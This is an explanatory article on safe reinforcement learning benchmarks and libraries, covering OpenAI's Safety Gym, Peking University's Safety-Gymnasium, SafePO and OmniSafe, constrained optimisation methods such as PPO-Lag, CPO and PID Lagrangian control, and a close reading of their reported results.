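# OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium: shared software for safe reinforcement learning research

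## Safe reinforcement learning and OpenAI's Safety Gym

OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium are open-source software packages for research on safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University, released both in 2023. OmniSafe is a library of learning algorithms. Its paper, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), appeared as a preprint in May 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in September 2024 (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks for training and scoring such algorithms. Its paper, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In October 2023, several of the same researchers applied the same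 formulation to language models in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), training a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harmfulness below a limit.

Both packages build on Safety Gym, a set of tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by its researchers Ray, Achiam and Amodei. OpenAI later stopped maintaining Safety Gym. The 2023 packages reuse many of its tasks and are based on much of the same reasoning about why researchers should share tasks.

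### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program steering a simulated robot) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it makes mistakes during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the release, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and may hit somebody working nearby. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected that simulators would prove too crude for problems involving people and that training would move into the real world. Mistakes made during training would then matter as much as the trained agent's behaviour.

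The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every unsafe event, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected reward but left the safe zone very often. With a weight of 5, it stayed inside the zone but never learned to earn reward.

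Constrained reinforcement learning asks the designer for a tolerable amount of harm and leaves the penalty to the algorithm. OpenAI explains this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At every time step the environment returns a reward and, separately, a cost, which in Safety Gym's standard tasks is 1 if something unsafe happened in that step and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in an episode on average, C(π) for its average total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

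maximise R(π) over all policies π for which C(π) ≤ d

The general definition allows several costs, each with its own limit. Theoretical papers also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. Ray and colleagues used undiscounted totals in their experiments, merged all unsafe events into one cost, and set the limit d to 25. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so a policy counts as safe if it does something unsafe on at most 25 steps per episode, on average.

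A limit on average cost still allows some episodes to have much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a stricter alternative, reports results on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal. One standard method had a mean cost of 16.65 during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. Other formulations limit the probability of a bad episode or the average cost of the worst episodes. Ray and colleagues mention these but use the simple expectation, as do most later benchmark results.

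### How algorithms hold cost under the limit

The plainest approach is the Lagrangian method. It maximises R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ acts as the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience the algorithm improves the policy a little by this yardstick and then moves the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + k × (measured cost − d))

Here k is a step size. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and k is 0.01. If the policy averages a cost of 48 per episode, λ rises by 0.01 × 23 = 0.23, which increases the penalty for unsafe steps. If the next batch averages 15, λ falls by 0.10. It never drops below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for Safe Policy Optimization, another of the Peking team's libraries, also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause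 wild changes in the policy. Researchers can add this method to most existing algorithms. PPO-Lag adds it to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that ignores cost, and TRPO-Lag adds it to the older Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which restricts how far each update may move the policy.

Because the multiplier accumulates past violations, it reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show a training run in which cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout. When cost falls back to the limit, λ is at its peak and keeps pushing cost down; λ then decays too far and cost rises again. Their solution, borrowed from the PID controllers of industrial engineering, adds one term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when cost is rising, before it crosses the limit. The extra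 terms damped the oscillations and gave the best results on Safety Gym up to that time. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between the PID version and TRPO-Lag on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning, so the gain may depend a good deal on the set-up.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculates the penalty at each update instead of keeping a running multiplier. It looks for the largest gain in reward among nearby policies whose predicted cost stays within the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far a single update can exceed the cost limit. The bound is loose because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which equals 10,000 at the common discount factor of γ = 0.99. The version of CPO that runs on a neural network also relies on linear approximations.

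Projection methods split each policy update into two steps. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), the first step improves reward while ignoring the limit, and the second moves to the closest policy that satisfies it.

### Safety Gym's tasks and metrics

By 2019 the field had a fair number of such algorithms but no sound way to rank them. Ray and colleagues observed that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods and therefore to tell which lines of research deserved more work. Some papers, including the one on CPO, compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state during training. Reinforcement learning in general had benefited from common test suites such as the Atari games,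 but safe exploration had no equivalent. So the OpenAI researchers built a set of tasks, proposed a scoring procedure and used both to evaluate existing algorithms, without introducing a new one.

Every Safety Gym environment places a robot in a cluttered arena. Point is a simple body that turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The robot must reach a marked spot (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button) or shove a box onto a target (Push), and a new target appears after each success until the episode ends. Five kinds of object can incur cost:

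- hazards, circles on the floor that the robot must not enter;
- vases, fragile blocks that it must not touch or move;
- pillars, fixed obstacles;
- buttons other than the highlighted one;
- gremlins, objects that move around and that the robot must keep clear of.

Safety Gym shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Each pairing of robot and task comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, and its nine environments are for checking whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 provide the 18 constrained environments, with level 2 much more crowded than level 1. The Safety Gym paper suggests a subset of six for groups with little computing power.

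Ray and colleagues score an algorithm on its final policy's reward and cost per episode, and on its cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run whose average episode met the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They include the cost rate because an agent that becomes careful only after thousands of collisions would be no use in a real factory. They concede that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can dilute a bad start. They rank any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that keeps it, however large the difference in reward. If two agents keep the limit and have trained for equally long, one ranks above the other if it is better on reward or cost rate and worse on neither.

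### The first baseline results

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, repeating each run with three different random seeds. Runs with the Point and Car robots lasted 10 million steps, and runs with Doggo lasted 100 million. They expressed every result relative to PPO so that they could average across different tasks. In the table below, a violation of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the limit by half as much as PPO's did, and 0 means that it stayed within the limit.

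| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly kept to the cost limit but lost most of their reward. CPO earned more than three times as much reward as PPO-Lag but removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, so it ranks lower under the paper's rule.

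This surprised Ray and colleagues because the 2017 experiments had come out the other way. In those experiments, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on tasks such as running in a circle or gathering apples among bombs. CPO held cost close to the limit, almost exactly so on the simplest tasks, while the Lagrangian method kept correcting too much or too little. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so the reversal cannot be blamed on a competitor's careless use of CPO. Ray and colleagues attribute it to the greater difficulty of the new environments and to errors in CPO's approximations, which keep it from satisfying the constraint in nearly all of them. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), credits Safety Gym with exposing the limits of CPO and prompting the turn to PID control.

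This is a very strong argument for shared tasks, but the ranking is less secure than it looks in the table because it rests on only three seeds. The authors tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned against reading the results as the best that any of them could do. They also left out a component of the 2017 version of CPO, a learned predictor of unsafe states that tightened the constraint in advance. In the original experiments, that predictor made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, although CPO came close to the limit without it too. Some of the gap in the table may therefore be due to this particular implementation.

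The averages also don't show that all the constrained methods failed on the Doggo environments. PPO-Lag kept its violation to 0.021 but had a return of 0.0, so it satisfied the constraint without making any progress on the task. CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. Ordinary PPO did learn to make the robot walk, so the difficulty was learning to walk and satisfy the constraint at the same time.

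### The objection to hand-written constraints

Some people in AI safety doubt that constraints address the main problem. A reward function that looks correct can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and a constrained agent needs a cost function as well. Whoever writes the cost function can overlook a kind of harm or accidentally encourage a new one. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem, that of getting a system to act as its users intend, from the reward function to the cost function.

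Ray and colleagues raise this critique themselves and reply that constraints can be combined with methods that learn objectives from people, since techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements should work equally well for a cost function. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety rules easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product helps little with the next, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Their paper tests neither claim experimentally.

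Safe RLHF tests whether people can supply a usable constraint without writing a formula for it. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a language model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, using a Lagrangian multiplier to balance reward against cost. After three rounds, human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful, so people evidently can supply such a constraint. They still have to set the standard behind it, since the crowdworkers judged safety against 14 categories of harm that the researchers had drawn up. The researchers also started with the requirement that every answer be harmless, but limited the average harmfulness instead because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the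 stronger condition.

The objection does not apply to Safety Gym itself, because its hazards are circles on the floor and its cost function is correct by construction. A good score there is evidence that an algorithm can respect a given limit, which is narrower than safety in the ordinary sense.

### Abandoned dependencies

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey, counts Safety Gym among the most popular public test suites for safe reinforcement learning. Safety Gym connects to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through mujoco-py, which received no updates or support after 2021 and works only with particular versions of a compiler, according to the Safety-Gymnasium paper by Ji and colleagues. Safety Gym itself is now an archive, and users should expect no updates, according to a notice on its front page reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source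 projects.

OpenAI's baseline algorithms had also become outdated. OpenAI had published their code alongside the tasks so that others could reproduce the 2019 results, and had written it in version 1 of the machine learning library TensorFlow. In the OmniSafe preprint, Ji and colleagues report that OpenAI never updated the code after its release and that TensorFlow 1 had been obsolete for years. To rerun the 2019 experiments or add to them, researchers first had to find old software versions that still worked together. Some groups had meanwhile built alternatives. The 2022 survey lists Bullet Safety Gym, a variant with more robots and tasks, but it uses a different physics engine, so its scores cannot be compared with the original ones. The Peking team replaced OpenAI's tasks with Safety-Gymnasium, which calls MuJoCo directly, and its algorithms with OmniSafe.

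## Safety-Gymnasium: the test tasks and the first results on them

OpenAI told users to install MuJoCo and mujoco-py before Safety Gym. Safety-Gymnasium needs one command, `pip install safety-gymnasium`, which fetches the simulator along with the tasks. According to the project's front page, the two latest releases are too large for Python's public package index, so users have to download the newest camera and GPU-simulator tasks by hand. The package also fails on Python 3.11 because it relies on pygame, a library that is incompatible with that version.

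Ji and colleagues repaired the old tasks as well as moving them. One of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors could not detect low objects, and its Point and Car robots shook excessively, so the team adjusted the physical parameters of both robots. This improves new experiments but makes their results harder to compare with old ones. For example, the Point robot moves differently in the 2019 and 2023 versions of a Goal task with the same name.

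### Cost as its own value

A learning program controls the simulator through a function called `step`. It passes in an action, the simulator advances by one time step, and the function returns the result. OpenAI kept the standard format of four return values. The last of these, `info`, is a dictionary of miscellaneous details, and cost was one entry in it. The new format, shown in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, has six values:

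```
Safety Gym:        next_observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
Safety-Gymnasium:  obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(act)
```

Safety-Gymnasium splits `done` into `terminated` (the task itself ended) and `truncated` (time ran out), following a change in the general-purpose Gym library. The Peking team added the separate `cost` value. An ordinary reinforcement learning program could run on Safety Gym without reading the cost, but on Safety-Gymnasium it stops with an error until its author changes it to accept the extra value. The package includes wrappers that move cost back into `info` for researchers who need the old format.

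Ji and colleagues also object to Safety Gym's default of reporting cost only as 0 or 1. Under that rule, nudging a vase incurs the same cost as sending it flying, and hitting two obstacles at once incurs the same cost as hitting one. But the formulas they give for their own speed, circle and robot-hand tasks also return only 0 or 1. A 0-or-1 cost does make the limit easy to interpret, because it is the number of unsafe steps allowed.

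### Robots, tasks and constraints

The navigation tasks use five robots. Point, Car and Doggo come from Safety Gym. Racecar, which is new, steers with its front wheels like a real car, and Ant walks on four legs with eight motorised joints. Each robot can attempt Goal, Button, Push and a fourth task called Circle. In Circle, the robot earns the most reward by moving fast around a ring, but it must not cross walls that cut off parts of the ring. Researchers can add tasks with little code. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, level 2 of Goal inherits everything from level 1, then enlarges the arena, increases the hazards from 8 to 10 and the vases from 1 to 10, and makes the vases count towards cost.

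Another group of tasks puts speed limits on six standard MuJoCo robots, including a humanoid, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer. The robots earn reward by moving fast and incur a cost of 1 on every step above a threshold. Safe reinforcement learning papers already used such tasks widely, but Ji and colleagues note that no official library existed, so researchers built the cost signal themselves. A shared definition helps a good deal, provided it stays fixed. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page, the team set each threshold at half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. Between versions v0 and v1 of the tasks, the swimmer's threshold rose from 0.048 to 0.228 and the humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41, so results on these tasks mean little without a version number.

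The camera-only tasks replace the usual readings of distance and direction with images. Safety Gym offered this option, but OpenAI had barely tested it and gave it low priority. The new scenes include a racetrack with barriers and a building site where a robot must push a box to a marked spot while avoiding fuel drums and restricted areas.

In the multi-agent speed tasks, several policies control one body, such as two policies that each move two of the Ant's legs. The policies share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks*, a body can be divided in many ways, but the team worked out speed thresholds for only eight divisions.

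The robot-hand tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. A ball drops near the right hand, which must catch it and throw it to the left hand. In one version, cost is 1 whenever a joint of the right forefinger bends sideways by more than 10 degrees, half of what the joint physically allows. A second version limits three of the finger's joints. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, these limits matter because a policy that works the joints too hard does no harm in simulation but could badly damage a real hand.

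All the tasks run in simulation, and Ji and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to complex real-world applications. They hope to transfer trained policies to physical robots in future work. They also acknowledge that the tasks do not cover every form of constraint, and they name safety in human–AI collaboration as the main omission. This gap is serious because OpenAI's original example of what a robot should not hit was a person working nearby, and the moving obstacles in these tasks are a crude substitute for people.

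### SafePO and the 54 environments

With the tasks, the team released SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), a library of 16 algorithms, each in its own file. Six do not take cost into account and serve as references, and the other ten are designed to keep it within a limit. The developers followed each algorithm's original paper, checked their code line by line against well-known public code where it existed, and then compared results.

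Ji and colleagues describe their experiment as an analysis of 16 algorithms across 54 environments. The 54 consist of 40 navigation environments (five robots, four tasks, two difficulty levels), six speed tasks for single agents and eight for multiple agents. No algorithm ran on all 54, because the single-agent and multi-agent algorithms have separate tasks. The results tables cover 13 of the 16 algorithms. The camera and robot-hand tasks, the most novel parts of the suite, are not among the 54, so they were released without baseline scores.

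In PointGoal1, for example, the Point robot drives to a series of goals among eight circular hazards. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal multiplied by a constant, plus a bonus on arrival. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, as in OpenAI's experiments. The table gives reward as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit.

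| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Unsafe steps per episode | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.93 | 48.2 | No |
| PPO-Lag | 0.47 | 1.50 | 37.6 | No |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.72 | 0.91 | 22.9 | Yes |
| CPO | 0.78 | 1.10 | 27.4 | No |

TRPO-Lag ranks first under Ray and colleagues' rule because it was the only one of the four to stay within the cost limit. CPO earned slightly more reward but exceeded the limit by about two and a half steps in a thousand. PPO-Lag gave up more than half of the reward and still exceeded the limit. PCPO, the projection method from 2020, was the best of the other methods that stayed within the limit, with a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.82. The tables give averages with no measure of spread, and every episode has a new random layout. CPO and TRPO-Lag were both close to the limit, so a repeat could easily reverse which of them stays within it.

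The main results table covers 20 navigation tasks, all at level 1. PPO-Lag stayed within the limit on 14 of them and CPO on 8, but CPO earned 0.67 of PPO's reward on average and PPO-Lag 0.36. OpenAI had found the same trade-off in 2019. It appeared again here with new code and additional robots, which is good evidence that it comes from the algorithms themselves.

Normalised reward can mislead when the PPO reference run went badly. On PointPush1, RCPO, another Lagrangian method, has a normalised reward of 5.30 while staying within the limit. The figure is this high because PPO hardly learned to push the box and scored only 0.82, against RCPO's 4.35.

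At level 2, some algorithms satisfied the limit but earned almost no reward. On DoggoGoal2, this was true of all eight constrained single-agent algorithms, each of which earned less than 1% of PPO's reward. OpenAI's baselines had also failed on tasks with this four-legged robot in 2019, four years earlier.

### The speed-limit results

On the six single-agent speed tasks, PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. This looks much better than any of the navigation results, partly because of how the task is defined. Reward comes mainly from speed, and the limit is half the top speed PPO reached in the team's calibration runs, so obeying it should reduce reward by roughly half. The 98% is also measured against PPO, which was not trained to slow down and whose Ant broke the speed limit on about 944 steps per episode.

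Some of the safe algorithms exceeded the cost limit on individual speed tasks, although Ji and colleagues write that all of them kept average episodic cost within it. TRPO-Lag's humanoid had a normalised cost of 2.38, which means it exceeded the speed limit on about 60 steps per episode. PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, a method that avoids some of CPO's approximations, both exceeded the cost limit with the swimmer, and TRPO-Lag narrowly exceeded it with the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The claim holds if "average" means the mean over all six tasks, where TRPO-Lag's cost is 0.98, but a low cost with one robot does not make another robot safer.

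The multi-agent results have more exceptions. MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO, exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks. MAPPO-Lag, the counterpart of PPO-Lag, exceeded it only on the swimmer, where its cost was 59.7. The swimmer row appears in the table of raw scores but not in the normalised one.

### Oscillation and PID control

The researchers also tracked cost throughout training by sorting episodes into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lag spent more time than CPO in both extreme bands, as one would expect from a multiplier that reacts late. CPO's costs clustered more tightly, but according to SafePO's documentation, it broke the limit more often than PPO-Lag, whose costs swung widely around a lower overall level. Swings were larger in the navigation tasks than in the speed tasks, which Ji and colleagues link to the greater randomness of the navigation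 environments.

CPPO-PID, which adds the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues to PPO, entered the strongly unsafe band less often than PPO-Lag during training and earned similar rewards. Ji and colleagues conclude from this that PID control reduces oscillation and improves safety. The final scores support this conclusion on the speed tasks, where CPPO-PID finished within the limit on all six and PPO-Lag on five. They do not support it on the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, where CPPO-PID finished within the limit on only 9, against 14 for PPO-Lag. A method can avoid the worst episodes during training and still settle slightly above the limit, as CPPO-PID did on PointGoal1, where its final cost was 1.05.

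Ji and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size, with too large a step causing oscillation and too small a step slowing learning. The PID version adds three more settings, each with a similar trade-off. They published one set of values for each algorithm, with larger networks for Ant and Doggo, so the poor navigation results may also reflect controller settings that suited other tasks better.

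### The same algorithm in different code

The team tested SafePO by comparing four of its algorithms with older implementations on four navigation tasks and six tasks with speed limits, using three random seeds. The older implementations came from OpenAI's baseline release, the RL-Safety-Algorithms library and, for FOCOPS, the original code.

Three implementations of the same algorithm, CPO, gave very different results on PointGoal1. The normalised cost was 1.10 in SafePO, 1.99 in OpenAI's code and 2.05 in RL-Safety-Algorithms. The reward was about the same in SafePO and OpenAI's code, at 0.78 and 0.81, but only 0.28 in RL-Safety-Algorithms.

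Ji and colleagues state that SafePO performs about as well as existing implementations or better, which is fair for CPO but not for PPO-Lag on PointGoal1. There, OpenAI's PPO-Lag earned a reward of 0.66 at a cost of 0.77, while SafePO's earned 0.47 and exceeded the cost limit at 1.50. OpenAI's version stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks, and SafePO's did so on two. SafePO's version did better on the speed tasks, earning more reward on five of the six.

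The claim rests mostly on a summary figure, the average reward across the ten tasks divided by the average cost. SafePO has the highest ratio for every algorithm, but the ratio is a poor measure of constrained learning. Take two policies that both earn 0.5, one with a cost of 1.0 and the other with a cost of 0.2. Both satisfy the limit, so under the constrained formulation they are equally good, yet their ratios are 0.5 and 2.5. Averaging the costs also lets very low costs on some tasks hide violations on others. SafePO's CPO broke the limit on all four navigation tasks, and its average cost is still a safe-looking 0.90. Counting the tasks on which each version kept the limit gives a different picture:

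| Algorithm | Code | Reward ÷ cost | Tasks within limit (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0.56 | 6 |
| CPO | OpenAI | 0.27 | 3 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.51 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.40 | 7 |
| TRPO-Lag | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.46 | 8 |
| PPO-Lag | SafePO | 0.64 | 7 |
| PPO-Lag | OpenAI | 0.41 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 0.52 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Original | 0.39 | 6 |

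The count is also flawed, because an agent can pass by doing nothing. OpenAI's Lagrangian methods passed on the humanoid task with at most 7% of PPO's reward, so the robot had probably not learned to run. SafePO may well be the better library overall, but on PointGoal1 its PPO-Lag is a much weaker baseline for a new algorithm than OpenAI's. If a paper names its baseline only as "PPO-Lag", readers can't tell which version the new method beat.

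## OmniSafe: one codebase for many algorithms

In 2023, the field's closest thing to a shared library of algorithms was still OpenAI's starter code from 2019. Ji and colleagues report in the OmniSafe journal article that this code contained four classical algorithms and that no unified framework had replaced it. Most other safe reinforcement learning algorithms had no public code, according to the *Introduction* page of OmniSafe's documentation. A researcher who wanted one of them as a baseline had to write it from the published equations, and papers often used different symbols for the same quantity. The developers think the lack of public code leads to incorrect implementations and unfair comparisons. In the documentation, they derive the algorithms in a common notation and link the derivations to the code.

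### Shared components and separate files

The Peking team built its two algorithm libraries in opposite ways. SafePO keeps each algorithm in a separate file, so a researcher can read PPO-Lag from top to bottom and change it without affecting anything else. But the files repeat code, so someone has to fix the same mistake in every file that contains it, and passages that should be identical can become inconsistent.

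OmniSafe implements each common step once, and its algorithms inherit it. PPO-Lag, for example, extends PPO with only about a dozen working lines, which create the multiplier, update it and include cost in the learning signal. This makes it easy to see how PPO-Lag differs from PPO and to add the same multiplier to another algorithm. Checking everything PPO-Lag does is harder, because most of its behaviour comes from the PPO code, the more basic policy-gradient code, the components that connect to the simulator and a file of default settings. Changing any of the shared code also affects other algorithms.

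### A PPO-Lag training run

A user can train and test PPO-Lag with four lines of Python:

```
import omnisafe
agent = omnisafe.Agent('PPOLag', 'SafetyPointGoal1-v0')
agent.learn()
agent.evaluate(num_episodes=1)
```

A preset file supplies the other settings, including the cost limit and the multiplier's step size, unless the user overrides them. The program then repeats one cycle until training ends.

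The cycle starts with a time step in the environment, here Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal1. Wrappers, small pieces of code around the environment, can cap the length of an episode, restart the simulator when an episode ends, rescale observations, rewards and costs, and convert the policy's output into the range of actions that the robot accepts. OmniSafe's *Adapter* documentation page lists seven of them. Rescaled rewards would be useless as scores, so OmniSafe also logs the original values.

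The adapter runs the current policy in the wrapped environment and stores every step in a buffer. In the documentation's example settings for CPO, one batch is 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, and training lasts 10 million steps. A PPO-Lag run with those settings would adjust its multiplier 500 times, once per batch.

The learner then takes the batch from the buffer. It contains the policy network and two further networks, called critics, which predict future reward and future cost. From these predictions it works out each action's reward advantage and cost advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost the action brought than expected. PPO-Lag first updates the multiplier λ from the average cost per episode, and only then updates the policy, using the combined signal:

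(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Suppose λ is 3 and an action brings 2 more units of reward than expected and 1 more unit of cost. Its combined score is (2 − 3) / 4 = −0.25, so the action becomes less likely despite the extra reward. The comments in the same source file give a formula for the policy update that omits the division by 1 + λ. Anyone who reimplemented PPO-Lag from that formula would get a score of −1 in this example, four times as large in magnitude.

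To save time, OmniSafe can run several copies of this cycle in parallel processes, each with its own simulators. The processes average their gradients (the proposed changes to the network weights), so every copy learns from all the data. OmniSafe also pools the measured cost across processes before updating the multiplier.

### Changing the problem with an adapter

The adapter also determines which problem the algorithm solves. Ji and colleagues give the example of Sauté, the method from *Saute RL*, which aims to keep every episode within a safety budget, not just the average across episodes. They write that a user only has to replace the adapter to convert an ordinary constrained problem into a Sauté problem.

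The Sauté adapter in OmniSafe's source code adds the remaining fraction of the safety budget to the agent's observation. This fraction starts each episode at 1. With a budget of 25, and ignoring a small correction for discounting, each unsafe step lowers it by 0.04. After 25 unsafe steps it reaches zero, and the adapter then replaces the task reward with a fixed value of zero or less. Because the observation includes the remaining budget, the agent can take a risk early in an episode and become careful later. PPO needs no multiplier here because the modified reward already penalizes exceeding the budget.

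The replacement is easy but does not guarantee a useful policy. In the appendix to the OmniSafe preprint, Ji and colleagues report that PPO with the Sauté adapter did well on the Ant speed task, with a reward of 2,979 and a cost of 16.8. On PointGoal1 it kept cost to 7.8 but earned a reward of only 1.99, compared with 25.4 for ordinary PPO. On CarButton1 its average cost was 51.9, about twice the limit, and its reward was negative.

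### The catalogue

The current table in OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms* has 35 safe algorithms. It groups them mainly by the data they learn from:

| Family | Learns from | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Fresh experience with the current policy | 13 | PPO-Lag |
| Off-policy | Stored experience, including that of older policies | 9 | SAC-Lag |
| Model-based | A learned model that predicts what happens next | 4 | SafeLOOP |
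| Offline | A fixed dataset, with no new trials | 3 | BCQ-Lag |
| Other formulations | A modified version of the problem | 6 | PPO with Sauté |

The algorithms also differ in how they enforce the limit. The table includes Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lag, projection methods such as PCPO, and P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO's objective. Three of the off-policy algorithms use control barrier functions, which come from control engineering and define a mathematical condition that keeps the system inside a safe region.

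The total is only a rough guide to the library's size because entries have been removed as well as added. The 2023 preprint had 33 entries, including three model-based methods (LA-MBDA, SMBPO and MBPPO-Lag) for which it gave no results. None of these is in the current table. Many of the other entries are closely related, such as the same multiplier applied to three off-policy algorithms. OmniSafe's modular design makes such variants easy to add.

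### The reproducibility claim

In the journal article, Ji and colleagues write that they rigorously tested the algorithms on Safety Gym and on speed-limit tasks to confirm that their results match those in the original papers. The six-page article has no table of results and refers readers to the online documentation. The preprint's appendix has results, but they support a narrower claim.

The appendix compares OmniSafe with other libraries only for seven basic algorithms that ignore cost. The team ran these on the six speed tasks alongside Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two established general-purpose libraries, and compared rewards. These are some of the scores for PPO:

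| Speed task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |

OmniSafe's PPO scored highest of the three libraries on Ant and Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah. It used the same settings for every task, while Stable-Baselines3 used settings chosen for each one, which if anything put OmniSafe at a disadvantage. The table is reasonable evidence that OmniSafe's PPO is a competent implementation, but it does not show that the three libraries implement PPO in the same way, since their scores on Hopper differ by a factor of three.

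For the safe algorithms, the appendix gives OmniSafe's scores but not the original papers' results. The team could not check its CPO directly against the original results on these tasks, because Achiam and colleagues published CPO in 2017, before either set of tasks existed. The team could have compared its CPO with later papers' versions, but the appendix shows no such comparison.

The on-policy algorithms trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. CPO stayed within the limit on the Ant speed task, at 14.1, but exceeded it on all eight navigation tasks, with costs from 28.8 on PointGoal1 to 48.9 on PointButton2. OpenAI found the same weakness in CPO in 2019, using a different codebase.

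The offline methods did worse. The preprint tested four of them on four tasks, and none met the cost limit of 25 on any task. The lowest average cost was 41.3. SafeLOOP, a model-based method, earned a reward of 22.9 on PointGoal1 at a cost of only 0.04, with a tenth of the on-policy algorithms' training steps. PPO earned just 11% more reward, at a cost of 55.7. However, the model-based experiments covered only two tasks, both of the easier Goal type, and used a cost limit of 1, so the table can't be used to rank SafeLOOP against algorithms trained with a limit of 25.

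In these tables, some algorithms that end an episode early have an average cost of exactly 25.00. Their rule stops the episode once cost passes the allowed range, so the figure reflects that rule rather than what the policy would do if it continued.

Automated tests run 97% of OmniSafe's code, according to the preprint, and at least two reviewers must approve each change. These checks catch crashes and careless edits, but they are much less likely to catch an algorithm that runs without errors and learns slightly the wrong thing. OmniSafe's Experiment Grid launches many combinations of algorithm, task and seed from a single file, which makes runs easier to repeat than they were with OpenAI's code.

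### Why the implementation matters

The best evidence on how much an algorithm's implementation can affect results comes from outside safe reinforcement learning. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, training five agents per game with each implementation under the same settings. Half of the runs with OpenAI's Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

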